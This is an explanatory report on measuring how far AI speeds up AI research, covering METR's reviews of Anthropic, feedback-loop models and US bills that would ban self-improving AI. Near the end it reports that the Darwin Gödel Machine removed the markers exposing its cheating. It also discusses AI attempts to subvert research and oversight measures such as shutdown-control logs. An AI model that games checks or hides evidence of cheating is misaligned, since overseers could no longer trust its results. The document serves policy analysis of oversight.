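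Studies of older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, put the direct effect well below the threshold, which is why steady progress in those industries has required ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI also find the direct effect too weak to reach the threshold by itself. The outcome therefore depends on the indirect effect, through AI, which hardly existed a few years ago.

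To estimate the strength of the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the estimated figure has been about 9%. A five-point gain would double research productivity at the 15% threshold (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0), but raises it by only about half at the estimated rate (1.09⁵ ≈ 1.5).

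By this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain itself. The estimate is rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own speed, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic suspects that its own research staff, whose median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, did so. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been growing recently, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

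### Limits set by chips and experiment time

More AI researchers do not help much if they have to queue for the same chips. Suppose a laboratory's cluster can run 100 experiments a month, and AI raises the number of promising proposals from 100 to 1,000. The laboratory gains by choosing the best tenth of the proposals, but it can still run only 100 experiments a month.

How much this limit slows progress depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. If a better researcher learns as much from a small trial as others do from a large one, AI can partly make up for scarce chips. It can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, as AlphaEvolve did. If new methods can be judged only at full scale, the supply of chips will set the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that past progress in software efficiency has depended on ever larger amounts of computing, and that shortages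 of electricity or capital could limit that growth in future. Revenue from better AI could pay for more chips and data, but only as fast as suppliers can provide them.

Anthropic's own scenario for full recursive self-improvement includes this limit. Once AI systems build their successors in that scenario, the pace of development would depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly the systems find more efficient ways to use it. An acceleration could also be uneven, since AI might get much better at improving its own training without improving as fast at other work.

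Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings the organisation into the calculation. He models the whole research system, including the people, the computers and the rules for approving new work, and reaches a similar threshold:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives the company's development process, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

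Suppose a gain could raise later productivity by 20%, but the company gets only half of that because of slow reviews and failed tests, while further progress becomes 15% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 20 / 15, or about 0.67. If better reviewing raises the fraction to 90%, R rises to 1.2, and the laboratory has crossed the threshold with the same model. A regulator who tested only the model would miss the change. People could still be involved in every step, because the fraction the company gets depends on how efficiently it evaluates and adopts the AI's work, not on whether the AI works alone.

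In Burtsev's model, rapid progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A company that buys twice as many chips may advance faster while its R stays below 1, and another company's R may have passed 1 without any visible acceleration so far. Telling these cases apart requires estimates of a, χ and σ over several development cycles. Burtsev's scenarios illustrate how the model behaves and do not forecast dates.

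The length of the cycle limits how fast growth can happen, much as the generation time does in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If R is 1.5 and a successor takes six months to arrive, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) in a year. More research per month cannot push growth past this limit unless successors also arrive sooner. Growth may also end as good ideas within one approach run out and σ rises, although a major discovery could restart it.

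Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose R is 0.7 within each of two companies, and each company's improvements add another 0.4 through their effect on the other's research. Their combined R is 1.1. Improvements can spread between companies through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. To a regulator that examined each company separately, both would appear below the threshold.

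### Where the code-rewriting picture fits

Fortune explained recursive self-improvement as a model that improves "its own code". This popular picture gets one important part of this work right, because AI now writes the training code that produces its successors. Early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the training that led to the finished model.

When Claude rewrites training code, the model doing the work stays the same. To produce a new model, Anthropic has to gather the data, reserve the chips, run the training, test the result and decide whether to release it. AI can help with each of these tasks, but the company pays for them and can stop them.

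The share of code written by AI, the figure companies quote most readily, would make a poor legal trigger. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, compared with just over 80% for merged code alone. Google's share passed 50%, and the company still found no acceleration. The share also can't exceed 100%, so Anthropic's has little room to rise even if the loop becomes much stronger.

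Facts about the organisation would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth rate of their software efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also ask how companies divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Some of these figures require difficult judgements, such as who deserves credit for an advance. Others should already exist in company records. Google DeepMind, for example, gives its agents a computing budget, so it should be able to tell a regulator how large it is.

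## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research: METR's reviews of Anthropic

To measure how much AI agents speed up a company's research, someone has to establish the current pace of progress, compare it with an earlier pace, and work out how much of the difference AI caused. The company can count the computing power its agents use, but that count does not measure the speedup. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models, tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic in 2026. Its reviews are the best evidence so far on whether such a measurement can be exact enough to use in a law.

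### A safety case that outsiders could not check

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of employees who used the model.

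METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in a small sample. Even if all 15 people in a survey answer "no", as many as 18% of their colleagues could think "yes", because a random sample of 15 would include none of that 18% about one time in twenty (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). METR added that the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

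METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. If METR had only had Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. A regulator with the same report and no testers of its own would have had to trust the conclusion.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

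METR's evaluators had far better access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's team worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to.

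Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. The team said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the models' scores over time, dating unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees gained access. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

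The true uncertainty is greater, because the interval covers only the error in each model's score. METR also analysed the data in other ways, including with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

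It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year until October, then 29 points in the next year. The pace may have nearly doubled, in which case the index should rise another 29 points the year after. Or one discovery may have added 5 points at once while the other 24 came at 1.6 times the old pace, in which case it should rise only 24. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who replotted METR's graph (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump with Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points quite well, while a jump with no change of slope did not. Scores from the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely, so outsiders who saw only released models could have missed it.

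The choice of baseline matters as much. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. In the same example, an earlier pace of 20 points a year instead of 15 would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5.

### How much of the increase came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Separating AI's share from other causes matters if a law concerns only acceleration caused by AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast.

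The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the causes. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic had earlier credited human researchers with the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the people involved and that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advance were sensitive.

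The same secrecy limits METR's assessment. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. The public version leaves out estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), it also leaves out METR's reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full text. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers still have to rely on its judgement.

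Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were running out of hard questions, and that nobody knows how well progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to other work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported early signs of such contributions.

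Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that research labour has already sped up progress without chips for experiments running out. But two bottlenecks might appear later. A chip shortage that did not matter at twice the old pace could matter at four times. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so research on them would slow if the runs stopped growing, however many AI researchers a company had. Davidson considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

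### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The estimate is also compatible with the pace of progress only doubling, because progress depends on several things besides how fast researchers work.

Cotra shows why doubling the pace of AI progress could take much more than double the research labour. Suppose more training compute contributes 40 units of progress a year and better methods contribute 60. If compute's contribution stays at 40, doubling total progress to 200 requires methods to contribute 160, about 2.7 times as much as before. Finding better methods requires both researchers and chips for experiments. In a simple economic model that treats these as equally important, quadrupling research labour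 on the same chips only doubles the output. A laboratory would therefore need about seven times the labour (2.7² ≈ 7) to make output 2.7 times as high.

After months at the faster pace, the easiest ideas are gone and each new one takes more work. Cotra therefore estimates that the labour gain needed today is perhaps tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. The employees' figure of 12 is close to this, but the match is weak support because different assumptions about chips or remaining ideas would change her estimate a lot.

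A law that takes effect when staff become twice as productive would apply long before progress doubled. In this model, if chips and training compute keep growing as before, doubling research labour multiplies the output of methods by about 1.4 and raises total progress by only about a quarter.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in its own safety policy. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

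METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone was dishonest, because the main index has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

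If a statute set a limit at 2, the company and the regulator could each defend an analysis that put the result on the side they preferred. Lawmakers could reduce the dispute by fixing the benchmarks, the baseline period and the statistical method in advance. That would make the calculation repeatable, but the choice of baseline would still largely decide the result, and companies would know which benchmarks to train for.

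### Why people count lines of code

If self-improvement means a program rewriting its code, a natural way to measure it is by the share of code that AI writes. That figure is easy to collect because developers already keep a history of every change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

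This count leaves out decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. AI could write 90% of the code at two laboratories, with people choosing every experiment at one and agents choosing and running the experiments at the other. Both would report the same number, though the second would be much closer to a self-sustaining loop.

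A company can also easily shift the number by changing the definition, for example by including or excluding suggestions that a person accepts with one keystroke, or lines that AI wrote and a person later edited. If a law fixed the definition, an inspector could check the count against the code's stored history, but even an accurate count would barely track the pace of research.

A reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected more broadly to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because AI changes which work a company does. Jobs that people would have left undone, like Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, can raise AI's share of the work without bringing the next model closer.

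### Rating tasks on a scale

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a scale for rating how much AI contributes to a piece of work. Bodkin and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures for August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, and more than 90% of the work is rated "AI collaborates" or higher. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output.

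The share of tasks that AI leads is closer to what matters than a count of lines, because it covers whole tasks, but it still depends on how the work is divided. Suppose a project consists of nine routine jobs that take an hour each and one difficult decision that takes 31 hours. If AI leads the nine jobs, it leads 90% of the tasks but only about 22% of the hours. Splitting one routine job into five parts would raise AI's share of tasks without changing the work.

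Applying the labels also takes judgement. One rater may call a request "high-level" where another sees detailed instructions, and the definition of supervision covers both a supervisor who checks every result and one who approves everything without reading it. An inspector could have independent raters grade a random sample of tasks from the logs, which would expose careless or biased ratings. But even an accurate figure of 26% does not measure how much sooner the work was finished.

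### Task time horizons

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the model the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the horizon of the best models was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

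An outsider can run such a test without relying on the company's account of its work, but finding enough suitable tasks is difficult. *How to game the METR plot* points out that early estimates depended on only 14 tasks in the most important range of lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. A developer that trained on a few similar tasks could have raised its score considerably.

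The tests also become too easy as models improve. By early 2026, models could do nearly all the tasks in even METR's expanded set, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

The human times may mislead as well. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* notes that many of them come from people who were new to the project. If a newcomer needs three times as long as a regular member of the team, a task timed at three hours would take the team one hour. Adjusting for this would lower the horizon but leave its doubling time unchanged, as long as the ratio is the same for short and long tasks.

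A time horizon measures what a model can do, but how much the model speeds up AI research also depends on how the company uses it. A powerful model that staff rarely use for research would have a long time horizon but little effect on the pace of research.

### Controlled trials

A trial can directly measure how AI affects speed. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

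The result applies only to the tools of early 2025. METR's later data suggest that newer models do speed developers up materially. The study is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because the developers in it misjudged even the direction of the effect just after doing the work.

METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable too. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it. If AI halves the time for five tasks and saves 10% on five others of equal length, the average saving is 30%. But if developers withhold the first five, the trial finds a saving of only 10%.

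Developers also began to run several agents at once. Three tasks that each take two hours by hand take six hours in total. A developer running agents on all three at the same time might finish them in three hours. If a trial timed each task separately, it would record three hours per task instead of two, and AI would appear to make the developer 50% slower even though the same work was done in half the time.

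### Records of money, machines and people

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics that companies could use together, since each has weaknesses. Several come from ordinary business records. One is the capital share of research spending, roughly the part that goes to computing and other equipment instead of people. If a company spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers, the share is 80%. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing human labour, but the share also rises when chips become more expensive or the company runs larger experiments.

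Chan and colleagues suggest other metrics that help tell these explanations apart: the number of researchers, how they divide their time, and how a company distributes its computing power. If researchers spend less time writing code and more time checking it, while agents use a growing part of the computing budget, automation is a better explanation than the price of chips. Time-tracking software could collect some of this data, though employees may object.

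The proposal also covers oversight, the ability to understand research and keep informed control over it. AI can increase the amount of work to check while reducing the number of people available to check it. Companies could record how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, what they permit AI systems to do, and when a system tries to subvert the research. They could also check who had reviewed work that turned out to have serious defects. Chan and colleagues would be especially worried if AI took on more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased.

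They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. Promising subjects for the reports include the distribution of computing power, the capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions and attempts at subversion. Confidentiality would address some of the concerns that led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence, because officials could see figures that competitors could not.

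During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about this. Because the review was voluntary, METR had to accept the decision. An inspector with a legal right to the records could insist on seeing them, and one bill in the US Congress would create such a right for metrics of this kind. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which would not worry an inspector with legal powers.

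### Asking researchers to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues object that no value of these metrics marks the point where automation becomes excessive. They propose comprehension audits to test whether people still understand the research. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI.

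The team as a whole must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and must know the results well. Nobody has to explain what goes on inside the model beyond what the field already knows. If the team fails, it stops developing that piece of work and holds any release that depends on it until the team can explain the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases.

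The problem they describe is real. They quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. These projects may not resemble work inside a frontier company, and reviews with fewer comments can still be careful.

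Unlike most other instruments, a comprehension audit lets the auditor directly observe whether people understand the research. Memorised answers would not help much if the auditor could choose the work and ask follow-up questions. Comprehension audits could show that people have lost track of the research, but their main weakness is that they cannot measure acceleration. A team might understand everything it does while its models improve five times as fast as before.

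### What an inspector could verify

The table compares the instruments for an inspector who has access to a company's staff and records.

| Figure | What an inspector could verify | How a company could distort it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | The count, from the history of changes | By redefining "code" or "written by AI" | At once, but it hardly tracks pace |
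| Staff surveys | That staff gave these answers | By choosing the questions or the respondents | Within days |
| Epoch AI's scale | A random sample of ratings | By splitting tasks or rating generously | Within weeks |
| Time horizon | The score, by running the test | By training on similar tasks or withholding the best model | Before release, if the inspector can test internal models |
| Controlled trial | The design and the raw times | By choosing easy or hard tasks | After months, perhaps for an outdated model |
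| Change in benchmark trend | The scores and the calculation | By choosing the baseline or the benchmarks | After several new models |
| Spending, headcount and computing use | Invoices, payrolls and computer logs | By moving costs between categories or firms | Monthly or quarterly |
| Comprehension audit | Understanding, by asking questions | By coaching staff | During development |

The benchmark trend is the only figure here that measures the pace of progress itself, but its delay is a serious weakness. The change METR identified began in October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026. Even the assessment took about 12 weeks from the evaluators' arrival to publication. Time horizons grow by about 30% in that time even at the rate METR reported in March 2025, one doubling every seven months. A rule triggered only by a reliable estimate of acceleration would usually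 apply to models that the company had already replaced.

Financial and computing records come sooner and are harder to falsify, because suppliers and tax authorities hold matching documents. They show how a company is changing its research, but not how much faster it is progressing. A sharp rise in the computing power agents use could therefore justify sending in evaluators, who could test the internal models and read the evidence Anthropic kept out of METR's public report. Their estimate would still be a judgement with a wide margin of error. It would be enough to require a company to explain itself or take precautions, but a ban that depended on whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1 would be very hard to defend in court.

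## Bills that would ban self-improving AI

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), and Representative Ro Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act. Both bills would ban self-improving AI, and neither sets a figure for how much a company's pace must have increased. A prosecutor would instead have to show that a system fits a written description. Some of the descriptions refer to an AI that changes itself, and others to an AI that does AI research.

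### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, and a new regulator. Their short summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria. The first is that it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

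The first definition may have narrowed by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. The summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognition, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe AI that exceeds it. The difference could be journalists' shorthand, but it matters because the word "match" might extend the permanent ban to current models, which already match skilled people at many kinds of work.

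The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and obtain its approval before releasing one to the public.

Another ban covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Del Schlangen's November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, it applies to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system that shows any one of them is banned. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or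 biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI system modifying its own functions. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, without a definition.

Lawyers could read "could lead to" in two ways. The phrase might limit the list, so that the ban would not cover a program that rewrites its own settings file, because such a change could never lead to superintelligence. Or it might extend the ban to any unlisted feature that could lead to superintelligence, such as an unusually efficient way of learning from data.

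The Act forbids any person to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits. "Develop" covers the company that trains a model, and "fund" could cover its investors. "Possess" could cover anyone who keeps a copy of a downloadable model. The ban on deployment applies inside a company as well as outside it, which matters for self-improvement because a company can use a new model for research long before customers see it.

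Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and ignore it.

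Recklessness matters here because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone trains and tests it. Suppose a company's own forecast gives a one in three chance that its next model will greatly speed up AI research. If the company trains the model and the trait appears, its managers may not have intended it, but a prosecutor could argue that they knew of the risk. By the time a test reveals the trait, the company already possesses the system. But the sponsors' summary gives the new department the task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors seem to expect that companies could repair some models.

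### A trait that today's models may already have

The scope of the trait that concerns AI research depends on the meanings of "automate" and "greatly". If "automate" means doing all of AI research, no system had the trait in June 2026, according to Anthropic. If doing any part of the research is enough, the trait covers AlphaEvolve and also the simple programs that have long helped researchers choose training settings.

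Schlangen argues in Reason that the Act would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories are developing today. He writes that people could debate whether the doubling METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier. His best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. A press release does not prove what a model can do, and a court might give it little weight, but a company's lawyers would find it hard to argue that the sponsors meant to exempt such models.

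The sponsors might not see this as a flaw, because they want to stop the most advanced development for now. Sanders told reporters that the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, and that it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. Casar objected to voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk. According to Cappelletti, employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill.

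Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke of medical breakthroughs that AI could bring. The broad reading of the research trait would restrict more than his remarks suggest. Suppose a hospital downloads a strong general-purpose model to summarise patient records, and the same model could greatly speed up AI research at a laboratory with plenty of chips. Under the broad reading, the hospital possesses and deploys a system with the forbidden trait, even though it does no AI research.

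The example shows a problem with treating acceleration as a property of a model. Burtsev's calculation showed that the speed-up also depends on the organisation, so testers could reach different results for identical weights. The trait would also be difficult to remove, because a model uses much the same skills to write and debug training code as it does for ordinary software. A developer who removed those skills would lose one of the model's most valuable uses.

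### Self-modification in other texts

A ban on AI systems that modify their own functions comes closer to the popular picture of self-improvement, and it has a predecessor in the Senate. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It defines superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people at most kinds of tasks, and might be able to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could escape human control or oversight.

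A system counts as superintelligent under the older bill, S. 2938, only if it meets all three conditions. The newer bill, S. 5493, would make a system illegal just for modifying its own functions, and Roll Call's description mentions no requirement that the change threaten human control. A program that rewrites its own error messages would meet none of S. 2938's conditions but might still be illegal under S. 5493.

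The older definition also has milder consequences. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it does not ban superintelligence. Developers could not release a system without complying, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. "Release" means giving people outside the company access, so a developer in the programme could keep using an untested model for its own research.

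The Department of Energy would report its findings, including how far the tested systems can automate AI development. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, it would also propose options, which might include nationalisation. A loose definition is workable for an inquiry because officials can refine it as they learn, but a person who faces prison under one has to guess what the law prohibits.

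Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 issued a joint statement setting out "red lines" for AI development. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. One red line ruled out AI systems that copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. The statement applied the same rule to building new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers both the narrow and the broad sense of self-improvement. Other red lines concerned weapons, cyberattacks and deception, which also appear among the traits in S. 5493. The statement was an appeal to governments and developers, so its signatories did not have to decide what would count as approval.

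Khanna's bill would also allow self-improvement work with approval. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, describes the bill from a summary Khanna shared with CNBC; the text was not available to her on 29 September. According to the summary, the bill would outlaw recursive self-improvement by a model, as well as any model that, without human involvement, alters its core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Companies could do such work only after the government put safeguards in place and a new agency gave approval. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it.

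An auditor could check for changes to a model's shutdown controls much more easily than for changes to its core objectives. Shutdown controls are ordinary software outside the model, so a log can record which program changed them and when, provided that the model cannot edit the log. A log can't record changes to the core objectives in this way, because any fine-tuning might change them slightly and nobody can reliably read them from the weights.

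The criminal penalties Stan lists cover more definite acts. It would be a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging, containment or a kill switch, or for anyone to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, but a jury can decide whether an engineer disabled logging without deciding what self-improvement is.

### Five test cases

The table shows how each wording applies to five systems. The first three are the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Absolute Zero Reasoner and SEAL, or systems much like them. The last two are imaginary laboratories that use the same powerful model. In one, AI chooses, runs and judges most of the experiments. In the other, it does the same work but a person approves each step. The results in the table are based on what each system is set up to do.

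| System | S. 5493: modifying its own functions | S. 5493: automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Khanna's summary | S. 2938's definition | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that edits its own scaffold | Caught | Caught only if a small part of research counts | Unclear | Not caught | Caught, unless one approval can cover a whole run |
| Model trained on its own filtered output | Probably not caught | Caught only if making data counts as research | Unclear | Not caught | Not caught if people approve and run the training |
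| Model that directs its own weight updates | Probably caught | Probably not caught | Probably caught | Not caught | Caught, unless one approval can cover a whole run |
| Laboratory where AI runs most experiments | Not caught | Caught | Unclear | Caught only if the model meets all three conditions | Caught if AI builds new models without approval |
| Laboratory where people approve every step | Not caught | Caught | Probably not caught | Caught only if the model meets all three conditions | Not caught |

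The two traits in S. 5493 cover nearly opposite cases. The self-modification trait covers a $22,000 experiment that ran on a frozen model, but not a laboratory where AI is designing the next generation of models. The research trait covers that laboratory but hardly applies to SEAL, whose small model learned facts from short passages and never studied AI. Listing both traits leaves the Act with fewer gaps than either would alone, but also makes it too broad in both ways, so a hobbyist's self-editing tool and a general-purpose coding model could both be illegal.

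It is unclear whether SEAL counts as self-modifying, because the model writes the instructions but a training program written by people changes the weights. A court could say that the model modifies its own functions through a tool, as a person who takes medicine changes their own body, or that the researchers modified it with the model's help. On the second view, a company could keep its system from counting as self-modifying just by keeping a person in charge of the training program.

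The model trained on its own filtered output shows why leaving "recursively self-improve" undefined is dangerous. The phrase fits this model well in ordinary English, because each version writes the data that improves the next. If a judge accepted that reading, Khanna's ban would cover a routine method at nearly every leading developer. But if the judge required the model to start and control the process itself, the ban would not cover the method at all, including any future form powerful enough to worry legislators.

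The definition in S. 2938 is the only one of these that clearly excludes all three published experiments. In one test, the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that exposed its cheating, so it arguably modified itself in a way that escaped oversight. But the definition also requires human-level ability at most tasks, and the system was nowhere near that. This requirement excludes small experiments, but it also excludes a system that is far better than people at AI research and mediocre at everything else. Such a system could still build a successor that meets all three conditions.

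S. 5493 treats the two laboratories identically because it applies to what a system has the capacity to do, and their model has the same capacity whether or not somebody reviews its work. The Beijing statement distinguishes between them by whether that review takes place. This rewards a company for keeping people involved, but the company could comply with only superficial review. If agents propose 400 experiments a day and one employee approves them during an eight-hour shift, the employee has 72 seconds for each proposal and could approve every one without understanding any of them. A rule based on approval would therefore need something like the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

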